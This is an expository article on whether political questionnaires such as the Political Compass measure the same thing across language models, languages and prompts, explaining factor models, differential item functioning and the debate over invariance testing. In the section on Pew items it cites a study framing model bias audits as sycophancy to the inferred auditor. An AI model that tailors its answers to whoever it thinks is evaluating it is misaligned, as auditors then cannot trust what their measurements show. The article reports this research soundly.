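# Measurement invariance of political questionnaires given to language models

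## Political questionnaires and the profiles they give language models

A political questionnaire is a fixed list of statements and a scoring rule that turns a respondent's answers into a position on one or more political scales. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers began giving such questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and reporting the scores as the models' politics. The scores now come from many models and questionnaires, in several languages. Comparing them is sound only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in each case, which survey researchers call measurement invariance.

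The Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire, converts responses to 62 statements into an economic score and a social score. One statement is, in substance, that economic globalisation should serve people in general and not corporations. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sent each statement to a model in a separate message, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and asked for a single digit from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Each possible response carries points, and agreeing with the globalisation statement moves the economic score to the left. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. The test adds up the points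 on each axis and rescales each sum linearly to a number between -10 and +10. The test's operators do not publish the points, so researchers have reconstructed them. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis, where "libertarian" means opposed to authority over private life and implies nothing about markets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answering in English, scored -5.7 on the economic axis and -6.1 on the social axis.

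### The questionnaires

The Political Compass dates from 2001, and Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, know of no substantial revision since. Some of the disputes it covers have faded, and it omits newer ones. Several other online quizzes resemble it. 8values has 70 statements and reports four percentages: economic equality against markets, nation against world, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, used a questionnaire of this type with five answer options, including a neutral one. SapplyValues has 46 statements and splits the Political Compass's single social axis into separate axes for authority and cultural progress. IDRlabs, a website with personality and political tests, offers a Political Coordinates Test with an economic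 and a social axis, its own version of 8values, and a test named after the psychologist Hans Eysenck. David Rozado used all three IDRlabs tests in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024).

Voting advice questionnaires, such as Wahl-O-Mat in Germany and Smartvote in Switzerland, match voters with parties or candidates who have answered the same policy statements before an election. Wahl-O-Mat users agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 theses. Under the official matching rule, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) applies to language models, a respondent earns 2 points with a party for taking the same position, 1 point if exactly one of the two is neutral, and nothing for taking the opposite position, so full agreement earns 76 points. The rule produces a percentage for each party but no left-right coordinate. *Large Means Left* (2025) derives a coordinate by giving each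 party seats in an imaginary Bundestag in proportion to its agreement with the model, then placing the model on the line from the left-hand seats to the right-hand ones. Such a coordinate can change when the parties change their positions, even if the model's answers stay the same.

Academic surveys were built to describe populations. The World Values Survey has put a common questionnaire to national samples since 1981, and the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel does similar work in the United States. Because thousands of people have answered the same items, researchers can see which group a model's answers resemble without scoring each answer as left or right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did this with 1,540 Pew items. For each item, they measured how much probability would have to move between answer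 options, and how far, to turn the model's distribution of answers into that of Democrats or of Republicans. The smaller figure showed which party's supporters the model was closer to.

### How researchers obtain an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher has to choose what to count as the model's answer.

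The most common method is to let the model write a reply and record the option it picks. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did this, limiting each reply to five tokens and discarding any they could not read as one of the four digits.

A researcher with access to the probabilities can read them directly. Debevc and colleagues ended each prompt where the answer was due, took the model's raw values for the four valid answer tokens, and rescaled them into probabilities that summed to one. They then scored all four options, weighting each one's points by its probability. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* starts from probabilities but keeps only the most likely option, after averaging over two versions of the prompt, one with the agreeing options first and the other with the disagreeing options first. Reading probabilities makes it possible to test models that do not reliably follow instructions,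 but rescaling over four tokens discards any probability the model gave to other responses, such as declining to answer.

The remaining method is to let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. In a second experiment, Debevc and colleagues had models discuss each statement in prose, then added a short cue such as "Final answer key:" and recorded which of the four options the same model then favoured. When the prose contained an explicit stance, the option matched it in 95% of cases, but in only 75% for the smallest model. Other researchers do not use the questionnaire format. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), models act out scenarios in several stages while other models grade the text for ten traits, such as egalitarianism and individual responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 20.

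A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's answer. If an option has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model gives the four options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, probabilities of 5%, 15%, 60% and 20% at temperature 1. The chance of "agree" rises from 60% to about 85% at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 42% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always gives the most likely option.

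One pass through the questionnaire at a positive temperature is one draw from a distribution, so researchers repeat it to see how much the results vary. Levy Yeyati and colleagues made four runs at temperature 0.5. They avoided temperature 0 because it would have returned nearly the same answers each time, and counting those as independent observations would have exaggerated the evidence. The variation is usually modest. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran 26 models ten times each at temperature 0.7, and the standard deviation of a Political Compass coordinate stayed below one point for nearly every model. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, likewise found that the usual generation settings hardly affect the scores. However, repeated runs under one prompt don't show what a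 different prompt would have produced, and Kamal and colleagues found that the phrasing of the prompt can shift scores considerably.

### The left-libertarian finding

The early studies broadly agreed that conversational models score left of centre. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT 630 statements from voting advice questionnaires and, according to Bućan and colleagues' summary, found a consistent pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation. Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests in 2023, and it scored on the left in 14. In his 2024 study, he tested 24 conversational models, and most scored left of centre on both axes.

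Motoki and colleagues (*Public Choice*, August 2023) gave the Political Compass to ChatGPT 100 times with the questions in random order. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024), which catalogued the early work, lists their result as roughly (-4, -4), economic coordinate first. Motoki and colleagues' prompt also asked what an average Democrat and an average Republican would choose for every statement, so the model was answering in an openly partisan setting. Fujimoto and Takemoto used a plainer prompt and 20 repetitions and got about (-3, -5) for the same model family. Feng and colleagues (2023) traced political leanings from models' training text to their detection of hate speech and misinformation.

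Nearly all of this concerns instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and give answers people prefer, whereas base models have only learned to continue text. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, gave both kinds three tests, ten times each. The conversational models averaged left of centre on both axes, and the base models averaged near the middle. This does not establish that tuning creates the lean, because Rozado notes that base models often answer incoherently, which can also produce a middling score, and his analyses of free text found a slight left lean in base models too. Sakhawat and colleagues used answer probabilities to compare two of Meta's Llama 3 models before and after tuning. The larger model moved left on the economic axis, from -0.5 to -4.2, and away from the libertarian end of the social axis, from -4.3 to -2.7.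 The smaller one shifted in the same two directions. Two models from one family are too few to settle the question, but these results do not fit the idea that tuning pushes all models towards the left-libertarian corner.

Later models have kept to the same region, often further from the centre. Sakhawat and colleagues found 25 of their 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant. These are some of their averages, with the standard deviation over ten runs in brackets:

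| Model | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -6.5 (0.7) | -7.8 (0.7) |
| GPT-5 | -5.4 (0.3) | -6.1 (0.1) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | -4.6 (0.0) | -5.5 (0.1) |
| GPT-4o | -2.8 (0.3) | -4.9 (0.3) |
| Command R | -1.4 (0.7) | +0.6 (0.8) |
| Grok 4 | -0.4 (0.4) | -5.8 (0.3) |

Command R, from Cohere, is the one model outside the quadrant. The clearest exception comes from a separate test of seven models under ten wordings of the instructions. In that test, Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged +3.0 on the economic axis but stayed at -5.6 on the social axis. The Russian technology journalist Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, reports a similar tally from another project, in which 15 of 16 leading models consistently landed in one region. Maxim Lott runs a website, Tracking AI, that gives chatbots the Political Compass test every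 day.

The lean also appears without a quiz-maker's scoring key. All six of Törnberg and Schimmel's models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, on 57% to 63% of the 1,540 Pew items and on 75% to 82% of the 293 items that divide the parties most.

Results from free text are less uniform. Before the Swedish election of 2026, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, from analyses to social media posts, then compared the stance of each text with the positions of the parliamentary parties. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models were usually in the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood apart, on migration, crime and gender. These findings need not contradict the quiz results, because the middle of Swedish politics may lie well to the left of the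 Political Compass's zero, and a model asked for a balanced analysis has less need to take a side than one that must agree or disagree.

### What a score stands for

A political questionnaire given to people is meant to measure something that cannot be observed directly, such as a person's economic outlook. Psychologists call this a latent trait. If a person has an economic outlook, it should influence their answers to statements, called items, about taxes, trade unions and corporations. Each answer also reflects other things, such as a misread word or a special interest in the subject, but these effects cancel out when many answers are added up. The resulting score serves as an estimate of the trait. A score can be calculated from any set of answers, even if no trait influenced them.

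A language model can score near the center of a political questionnaire without giving moderate answers. Debevc and colleagues describe a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, whose coordinates lie near (0, 0). A person with that score would pass for a centrist, but the model chose one of the two "strongly" options on nearly 80% of items. Its answers pointed left and right equally often and so cancelled out, as they would if they did not depend on what the statements said.

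Researchers differ on what to put in the trait's place. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, use trait words for models only as names for systematic patterns in their responses, with no claim about an inner psychological state. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, go further and treat a political score as the product of an interaction, which depends on how someone asked as well as on the model. On the modest reading a score can still be informative, provided the pattern carries over from one way of asking to another. How far it does depends on what someone wants to conclude, and published work draws three conclusions from the same numbers:

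- Direction: models lean left, or libertarian.
- Position: a given model sits at a given point, say -5.4 on the economic axis.
- Ranking: one model stands to the left of another.

The same shift in scores can affect a model's position, ranking and direction differently. Suppose that a model's score under some condition (a language, an answer format, a questionnaire) is *t* + *b* + *d*, where *t* is the model's trait value, *b* is a shift that the condition gives to every model, and *d* is a further shift specific to this model. The position is then wrong by *b* + *d*. In a ranking of two models under the same condition, *b* cancels out, so only a difference between their values of *d* can make the ranking wrong. The direction is correct as long as the total shift is too small to move the score across zero, so it is much safer to call Gemini 2.5 Pro "left" at -6.5 than Grok 4 at -0.4. Direction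 also requires a meaningful zero, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that (0, 0) matches the average opinion of any actual public.

Sakhawat and colleagues place GPT-4o at -2.8 on the economic axis, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues, using the English questionnaire, place it at -5.7. Both scores are left-wing, but they differ by almost three points, several times the scatter between runs in either study. GPT-4o is 2.6 points to the right of GPT-5 in the first study but practically level with the closely related GPT-5.2 in the second. The two teams used different temperatures and different ways of arriving at a score, and may have tested different versions of the model, so readers cannot determine from the published figures alone which of these changed its position.

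## How measurement invariance and differential item functioning are tested

Two groups of people can average different scores on a political questionnaire because they hold different views, or because a translated word, an unfamiliar topic or a habit of avoiding extreme options changed how one group answered. Survey researchers have tests to tell these explanations apart, which examine how each item relates to the latent trait instead of looking only at total scores. The same problem arises with GPT-4o's two economic scores, which are almost three points apart. A group can be any set of answers obtained under one condition. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig et al., 2023) lists countries, languages, time points and methods of data collection among the things that researchers compare in this way. With language models, the groups could be answers in English and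 answers in Spanish, or answers under two wordings of the instructions.

### The factor model and the levels of invariance

The usual starting point is a factor model, a statistical description of how respondents in one group answer one item:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

In symbols, *x* = *ν* + *λθ* + *ε*. The trait *θ* is a property of the respondent, while the intercept *ν* and the loading *λ* are properties of the item and may differ from group to group. The error *ε* covers everything else that affects the answer and averages zero. Leitgöb and colleagues give the example of a scale of attitudes to immigration, with three items on whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. A respondent's attitude influences all three answers, so the answers rise and fall together across respondents. Under the factor model, the covariance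 of two items equals the product of their two loadings and the variance of the trait. Researchers estimate the loadings by looking for values that reproduce the covariances in the data.

Errors cancel out in a group average, so a group's mean answer to an item is *ν* + *λα*, where *α* is the group's mean on the trait. The difference between two groups' mean answers is therefore

(*ν*₂ − *ν*₁) + (*λ*₂*α*₂ − *λ*₁*α*₁).

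If both groups have the same intercept and loading, the difference reduces to *λ*(*α*₂ − *α*₁), which comes only from the trait. Otherwise, the difference also includes the effect of the groups' different intercepts or loadings.

Researchers test measurement invariance in stages. Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same trait in every group, though perhaps more strongly in one group than in another. It doesn't permit any comparison of results. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that one unit of the trait changes the answer by the same amount in every group. A researcher can then compare how strongly age is related to attitudes to immigration in Germany and in the United States, but can't say which country is more hostile to immigrants. That requires scalar invariance, which adds equal intercepts. Some researchers also test whether the error variances are equal,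 but most leave this out because comparing means or relationships doesn't require it.

Researchers test invariance by repeatedly fitting the factor model to the data from all groups together. They first let each group have its own loadings and intercepts, then require common loadings, then common intercepts too. Each requirement worsens the fit, and researchers have to decide how much worse is acceptable. A chi-square test can compare the fits, but in large samples it rejects a requirement over trivial differences. Most researchers now rely on two other measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factor model fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated. Its best value is 1, and researchers usually consider values above 0.95 good. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the factor model's complexity,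 and lower is better. A requirement is acceptable if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015, under a rule that Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, traces to a 2007 paper by F. F. Chen.

Suppose CFI is 0.970 when each group has its own loadings and intercepts, 0.965 when the loadings are common, and 0.930 when the intercepts are common too. The first drop, of 0.005, is acceptable but the second, of 0.035, is not, so the data support metric but not scalar invariance. The limits on acceptable drops are conventions. Fischer and Karl (2019) note in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* that researchers disagree about which indices and cutoffs to use, and that some indices penalise factor models with high loadings, even though these models are more reliable.

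### An invented example

An invented questionnaire has four equally weighted items on economic policy. Each answer is scored from 1 to 5, with 5 as the most right-wing, and the total score is the average of the four. One group answers in language A and another in language B, and both groups have a mean of 0 on the trait being measured. All loadings are 1, and all intercepts are 3 except the one for item 3 in language B. Item 3 proposes less regulation, and the translator into B rendered "regulation" with a word closer to "red tape". People answering in B are therefore more likely to agree with the item than people answering in A at the same level of the trait, and their intercept is 3.8.

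| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Scale mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Language B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The scale means differ by 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, although the groups do not differ on the trait. A researcher who compares only these means will report that speakers of B are slightly more right-wing.

A real trait difference of 0.2 would raise all four item means by 0.2, because every loading is 1, but in the table one item accounts for the whole gap. A factor model with common intercepts can't reproduce that pattern, so with enough respondents it would fit clearly worse than one with separate intercepts, and scalar invariance would fail. Metric invariance would hold, since the loadings are equal.

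One faulty item matters less in a longer questionnaire. The economic axis of the Political Compass uses 18 statements, and if all of them counted equally, a shift of 0.8 in one of them would change the average by 0.04. Shifts in several statements would add up if they went in the same direction and partly cancel if they went in opposite directions.

### Ordered answers and two kinds of DIF

The factor model treats an answer as a quantity on a continuous scale. The Political Compass offers four ordered options, and nothing guarantees that the step from "disagree" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". For such items, researchers replace the intercept with a set of thresholds. One common choice is the graded response model, in which the probability of choosing option *k* or a higher one is

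1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*ₖ))).

The slope *a* corresponds to the loading. The threshold *b*ₖ is the trait level at which a respondent has a 50% chance of choosing option *k* or higher. An item with four options has three thresholds. The probability of choosing exactly option *k* is the formula's result for *k* minus its result for the next option up.

An invented item in favour of tax cuts has a slope of 1.5 and thresholds of -1, 0 and 1, with higher trait values meaning further right. A respondent at 0 has a 50% chance of agreeing at all and an 18% chance of agreeing strongly. If all three thresholds are 0.5 lower in another language, a respondent with the same trait value has a 68% chance of agreeing at all and a 32% chance of agreeing strongly. This is an example of differential item functioning (DIF), in which respondents at the same level of the trait answer an item differently depending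 on their group.

Because the slope stayed the same, agreement is more likely in the second language at every trait level, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the slopes differ. If the middle threshold is 0 in both groups but the slope is 1.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second, respondents with a trait value of 0 have a 50% chance of agreeing in both groups. At a trait value of 2 the chances are 95% and 73%, and at -2 they are 5% and 27%, so the item separates left from right less sharply in the second group. The effect can disappear from the group average if equal numbers of respondents are on both sides, but it remains for a respondent near one end.

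### Finding the items

A common way of detecting DIF is ordinal logistic regression, which compares the answers of respondents who have similar trait levels but belong to different groups. The researcher first needs an estimate of each respondent's trait, either the total score or an estimate from the graded response model. For each item, the researcher then fits three regressions, as *A Simulation Study to Assess the Effect of the Number of Response Categories* sets out:

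- trait only: logit P(*Y* ≤ *k*) = *α*ₖ + *β*₁*θ*
- trait and group: logit P(*Y* ≤ *k*) = *α*ₖ + *β*₁*θ* + *β*₂*g*
- trait, group and their product: logit P(*Y* ≤ *k*) = *α*ₖ + *β*₁*θ* + *β*₂*g* + *β*₃*gθ*

Here *Y* is the answer, *g* is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If the trait fully explains the answers, knowing the group shouldn't improve the prediction. If adding *g* improves it, this suggests uniform DIF. If adding the product *gθ* improves it further, this suggests non-uniform DIF, because the effect of the trait then depends on the group. To judge an improvement, the researcher doubles the gain in log-likelihood and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. For one added coefficient, the critical value at the usual 5% level is 3.84.

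*The equivalence of measures on the Connectedness to Nature Scale* applies this procedure to Spanish and American respondents. For item 6, adding the group improved the chi-square value by 49.3 and adding the product improved it by only 0.5 more, which clearly indicates uniform DIF. For item 3, the gains were 3.5 and 0.8, both below the limit. The regressions above assume that the trait and the group have the same effect at every step between answer options. Only three items met this condition, so the others needed regressions with extra coefficients.

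With enough respondents, even a tiny group effect is statistically significant, so researchers also check the effect's size. This is especially important with language models, which can answer the same questionnaire thousands of times at little cost. Schalet, Kaat and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 4th Annual PROMIS Health Organization Conference* (2018), compared English, German and Dutch answers to 19 items on physical functioning. They started from the conventional limit of 0.02 for the change in pseudo-*R*², which measures how much better the regression predicts the answers.

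The trait estimate is another problem, because it comes from the same items, including any that have DIF. In the invented example, a person answering in language B gets a total that is slightly too high. This person will have given slightly lower answers to the three sound items than people in language A with the same total, so those items can seem to have DIF as well. The remedy is to repeat the analysis. *Exploring differential item functioning in the SF-36* removed the flagged items from the total and tested all the items again, until two consecutive rounds flagged the same ones. *Assessing the effect of child's gender on their father–mother perception* used a related procedure, which starts with trait estimates from the graded response model and re-estimates them after each round to allow for the flagged items.

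DIF between two language versions can come from differences between the samples rather than from the translation. The people who answered in one language may be older or have different illnesses. *The Patient Reported Inventory of Self-Management of Chronic Conditions (PRISM-CC)* compared English and Swedish respondents, then repeated the comparison after restricting the English sample to people over 40, to see whether differences between the samples explained the result.

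### Anchor items and partial invariance

Putting two groups on one scale requires at least one anchor, an item that works the same way in both groups. In the invented example, item 1 is sound. If the researcher picks it as the anchor, the estimated trait difference is 0, because the item's mean is 3.0 in both languages, and the excess of 0.8 on item 3 shows up as DIF. If the researcher picks item 3 instead, the estimated trait difference is 0.8. Items 1, 2 and 4 then appear to have DIF of -0.8 each, and item 3 appears to have none because the researcher assumed it had none. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of detection methods, works through a similar reversal.

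Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data, so many researchers require only partial invariance, letting the faulty items have separate intercepts or loadings in each group and keeping the rest equal. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, methodologists have proposed that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough. A few studies found this inadequate, but a detailed simulation in 2019 found that partial invariance worked well under various conditions. Partial invariance corrects the estimated trait means but not the raw scale means, which would still be 0.2 apart in the invented example. Published political scores for language models are usually raw scores.

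Other methods do not require the researcher to identify in advance which items are free of DIF. The alignment method assumes that most loadings and intercepts are the same across groups and a few differ. A Bayesian alternative lets all of them vary slightly. It works well when there are many small differences that cancel out, but it can mislead when differences are large or systematic. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) proposes choosing the trait difference between groups that minimizes the total absolute DIF.

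The invented example shows how the last of these works. With a trait difference of 0, the total absolute DIF is 0.8, all on item 3. With a difference of 0.2, each of the three sound items has DIF of -0.2 and item 3 has 0.6, so the total is 1.2. With a difference of 0.8, the total is 2.4. The method picks 0 because it gives the smallest total, and this is the right answer. If the translator had shifted three of the four items by 0.8, the method would pick 0.8 and flag the one sound item. The method relies on most items being free of DIF, and the answers alone can't confirm that.

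### A shift in every item

Now suppose the intercepts of all four items are 0.8 higher in language B, so every item mean is 3.8 in B and 3.0 in A. A true trait difference of 0.8 with no DIF would produce exactly the same distribution of answers, so more data could not distinguish the two. In general, adding *c* to everyone's trait in one group has the same effect as adding *λc* to each item's intercept, where *λ* is the item's loading. When the loadings are equal, every intercept shifts by the same amount.

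Psychometricians call this an identification problem, meaning that two different sets of values fit any possible data equally well. The data can show only whether one item has shifted relative to another. *Differential Item Functioning* describes methods that test only these differences between pairs of items. To go further, the researcher needs an item known to be sound, called an anchor. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) makes the same point for anchors known in advance, and that knowledge has to come from a source other than the answers being tested.

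Bratt found what appears to be a real case in the European Social Survey, which asks people every two years how much they trust others and their political institutions. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round let people fill in the questionnaire themselves, while the others kept their interviewers. Reported trust fell sharply in the countries that switched and not in the others, and the fall was absent from the next round, when all countries used interviewers. The likely explanation is that people express more trust when an interviewer is present. The countries chose their own methods, so this was not an experiment, but a real fall in trust is unlikely to have followed the method of data collection so closely.

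The invariance test didn't detect the problem. For political trust, 18% of the loadings and thresholds differed between countries in that round, compared with 27% in the round before and 23% in the round after, so by this measure the countries had become more comparable. The researcher could see the problem only with outside information, in this case the other rounds and a record of which countries had stopped using interviewers.

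The same limit applies to language models. If an answer format shifts a model's answers to the left by a similar amount on every item, item-level tests will count the shift as part of the trait. This uniform shift is the *b* in the earlier description of a score as *t* + *b* + *d*. A claim about a model's exact position could then be wrong even if the questionnaire passed every invariance test.

### How political scales fare among people

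Perhaps the simplest political measure asks people to place themselves between left and right. Weber (2011), in *Testing for measurement equivalence of individuals' left-right orientation*, tested this question in 25 countries, using the 2008/09 round of the European Social Survey and treating East and West Germany separately. Everyone first answered on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). At least 20 minutes later, one random group answered the same question again, and another answered a version with the ends labelled "extreme left" and "extreme right". Weber used the "extreme" version as the fixed scale, reasoning that nobody can be further left than the extreme left, and estimated how answers on the ordinary version related to it.

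People with different levels of education or political interest used the scale in the same way. So did people in most countries, where the relation was

answer = -0.31 + 1.06 × opinion.

In East Germany, Finland and France it was

answer = -1.31 + 1.28 × opinion.

The difference hardly matters near the middle, since an opinion of 5 gives an answer of about 5 on either line. An opinion of 2 gives 1.8 on the first line and about 1.3 on the second. Because most people placed themselves near the middle, correcting for the difference barely changed the national means. Finland's changed most, from 5.72 to 5.47. The corrected and uncorrected means correlated at 0.99, and no country moved more than three places in the ranking.

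That result may not hold for language models, because several of them score more than halfway from the centre to the left end of the Political Compass's economic axis, and a difference in slope has its largest effects far from the centre. Weber's findings also cover only people who answered. The share who did not place themselves on the scale was 1% in Britain and 43% in Ukraine, and it is not known how these people would have used it.

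Invariance is harder to establish for scales with several items. In *Comparative Survey Analysis* (2018), a journal issue edited by Bart Meuleman, Eldad Davidov and Daniel Seddig, Wiebke Breustedt tested questions about trust in political institutions in 32 democracies. Even configural invariance held in only 19 of them, and only without the item on the civil service. Full invariance held in three. In the same issue, Diana Zavala-Rojas found that bilingual people gave largely equivalent answers to questions about politics in both of their languages, though the two versions did not correlate perfectly. Because the same people answer both versions, differences in the results can't come from comparing different people.

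In a registered report, Brandt, He and Bender (2021) tested whether psychological scales work the same way for people on the left and on the right. A journal had accepted their analysis plan in advance, which left little room to choose a method after seeing the results. They analysed 24 scales with about 161,000 American respondents and 11 scales with about 5,100 Dutch ones, covering 28 constructs that included political attitudes such as right-wing authoritarianism, personality traits and self-esteem. For each scale, they tested one item at a time and used all the others as anchors.

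Every scale had some differential item functioning (DIF) when the analysis included both the direction and the extremity of people's views. The share of items with DIF by left-right ideology ranged from 0% for agreeableness in the United States to 92% for social dominance orientation, a measure of support for hierarchy between groups. One affected item was "People get what they deserve", from a scale of belief in a just world. Conservatives agreed with it more than liberals with the same level of belief in a just world, and answers to it were more closely tied to that belief among liberals.

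Brandt and colleagues compared the estimated difference between left and right before and after correcting for DIF. The correction would have changed a researcher's conclusion, by the usual standard of significance, in only two of the 35 comparisons, both Dutch. Items tended to have DIF in both directions, so much of it cancelled out. The sizes of the differences were less stable. The gap in belief in a just world fell from 1.31 to 0.95 on the scale of the latent trait, and the gap in authoritarianism fell from 4.16 to 3.61.

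I would put more weight on the finding that DIF is widespread than on the reassurance about its effects.

The anchors were the other items on the same scale. Where most of those also have DIF, the correction is itself uncertain, as Brandt and colleagues acknowledge. Significance is also a lenient standard in samples this large. An estimate can shrink by a quarter and stay significant, so the check supports claims about direction much better than claims about size.

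### The dispute over strictness

If invariance often fails but the conclusions often still hold, the tests may be too strict. Christian Welzel has argued this for years against much of the field. In a reply that Maksim Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel objected to judging a measure by its "internal coherence", meaning how closely its items relate to one another. He preferred to judge it by its "external linkages", meaning its relations with other things it ought to predict. Welzel and three co-authors developed this argument in a 2021 article, which called non-invariance an overstated problem.

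The factor model is reflective, meaning that it treats the answers as effects of a trait, so the items should correlate. A formative score is a sum of components that need not correlate. In Bratt's example, the total units of alcohol a person drinks is a meaningful score even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine. One argument Welzel and his co-authors make is that scales of values are formative, so the factor model is the wrong standard for them.

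Researchers also dispute what a failed test means. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert argue that non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact of different group means on scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in one country picks the highest option, the answers vary little and the correlations between items shrink. Loadings can then differ from those in another country even if the items measure the same thing in both. They also argue that comparisons between countries use averages over many people, in which individual errors largely cancel.

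Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and his co-authors give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative. For scales with fixed ends, they point to factor methods for ordered answers, which use thresholds instead of treating the options as points on an unlimited scale. Their most telling objection is to external linkages, such as a correlation between countries' scores and their levels of democracy. Such a correlation is evidence only if the scores are already comparable. A translation problem that raised scores in the more democratic countries would strengthen the correlation and make the measure look better.

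The formative argument partly holds for political questionnaires. Wahl-O-Mat's percentages count agreements with a party, and they make sense whether or not the 38 theses reflect a single trait. But translation errors can still distort a formative score. In the invented example, item 3 raises the score in language B without any difference in views, and calling the total formative does not remove the 0.2 difference.

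Bratt tried to settle part of the dispute with data on trust from 39 countries and almost 547,000 respondents. Scalar invariance failed across countries, but simple national averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores from the alignment method, which corrects for differences between items. The agreement was usually as close within single countries over time, but the correlation for political trust in Belgium was only 0.79. The simple averages also understated the uncertainty in the results. Bratt concludes that averages are often good enough for describing countries, but that researchers should still test for invariance.

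High correlations are better evidence for rankings than for positions, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even when one is always a point higher. Both of Bratt's measures come from the same answers, so a shift across all items, like the one in the countries without interviewers, affects both. Averaging over more people, or over repeated runs of a language model, reduces random error but does not remove such a shift.

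## What counts as a respondent, and whether the items form the expected factors

A factor test needs respondents who differ on the trait. If they all had the same trait value, the factor model would predict zero covariance between every pair of items, however good the questionnaire. Survey researchers get variation in the trait by asking several hundred people. There is only one GPT-5, so a researcher testing a questionnaire on it has to decide what to use in place of those people.

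The respondents in published studies have been repeated runs of one model, a collection of different models, or one model answering under many personas, which are instructions to answer as a described person. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) note in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* that a model might resemble a population, because it learned from text by a great many people, or it might resemble one average individual, and that nobody can validate a questionnaire on one individual.

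### Repeated runs of one model

Suppose a researcher gives one model the 18 economic statements of the Political Compass 400 times, at a positive temperature and with each statement in a separate message. The model's trait value is the same in every run, and only the random draw of each answer varies. The answer to statement 1 in run 7 is no more related to the answer to statement 2 in run 7 than to the one in run 212. The researcher could shuffle the 400 answers to each statement without losing any information. Apart from chance, the covariances between statements are zero, so there is no shared variance for a factor model to explain.

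Putting the whole questionnaire into one conversation produces covariances between items because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. These covariances measure how closely its later answers follow its earlier ones. Changing the temperature between runs also produces covariances. A higher temperature makes unlikely options more likely, which pulls the average answer to most items towards the middle of the scale, so items with similar averages move together. A factor analysis would then produce a factor that represents temperature.

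Peereboom and colleagues gave two personality questionnaires, the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadism, to three GPT models and 365 people in Britain. They collected 401 runs from each model, with a new temperature between 0 and 1 for each run. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to several items in each questionnaire never varied, so factor analysis was impossible. On the dark-trait scale, the other two models' answers to different items were too weakly related to justify one. On the HEXACO, the solution for GPT-3.5 contained impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and the calculation for GPT-4 did not converge. Because the expected six factors did not fit the human answers well either (CFI = 0.75), the study is weak evidence about how far the structure of models' answers differs from people's. It does provide good evidence that repeated runs do not supply the data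 needed for a factor test.

These questionnaires measure personality, but respondents are counted the same way for political ones. Repeated runs under one prompt give a more precise estimate of the model's average answer, but they do not add respondents. For a factor test, the 100 repetitions of the Political Compass in Motoki and colleagues' study of ChatGPT are therefore a sample of one.

### Each model as one respondent

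If each model counts as one respondent, the variance comes from differences between models, such as their training text and later tuning. This choice is natural for rankings, which compare models with one another, but it cannot reveal anything that all the models share. For example, if tuning moved every model three points to the left, the variances and covariances would not change. A factor that separates models also need not separate people.

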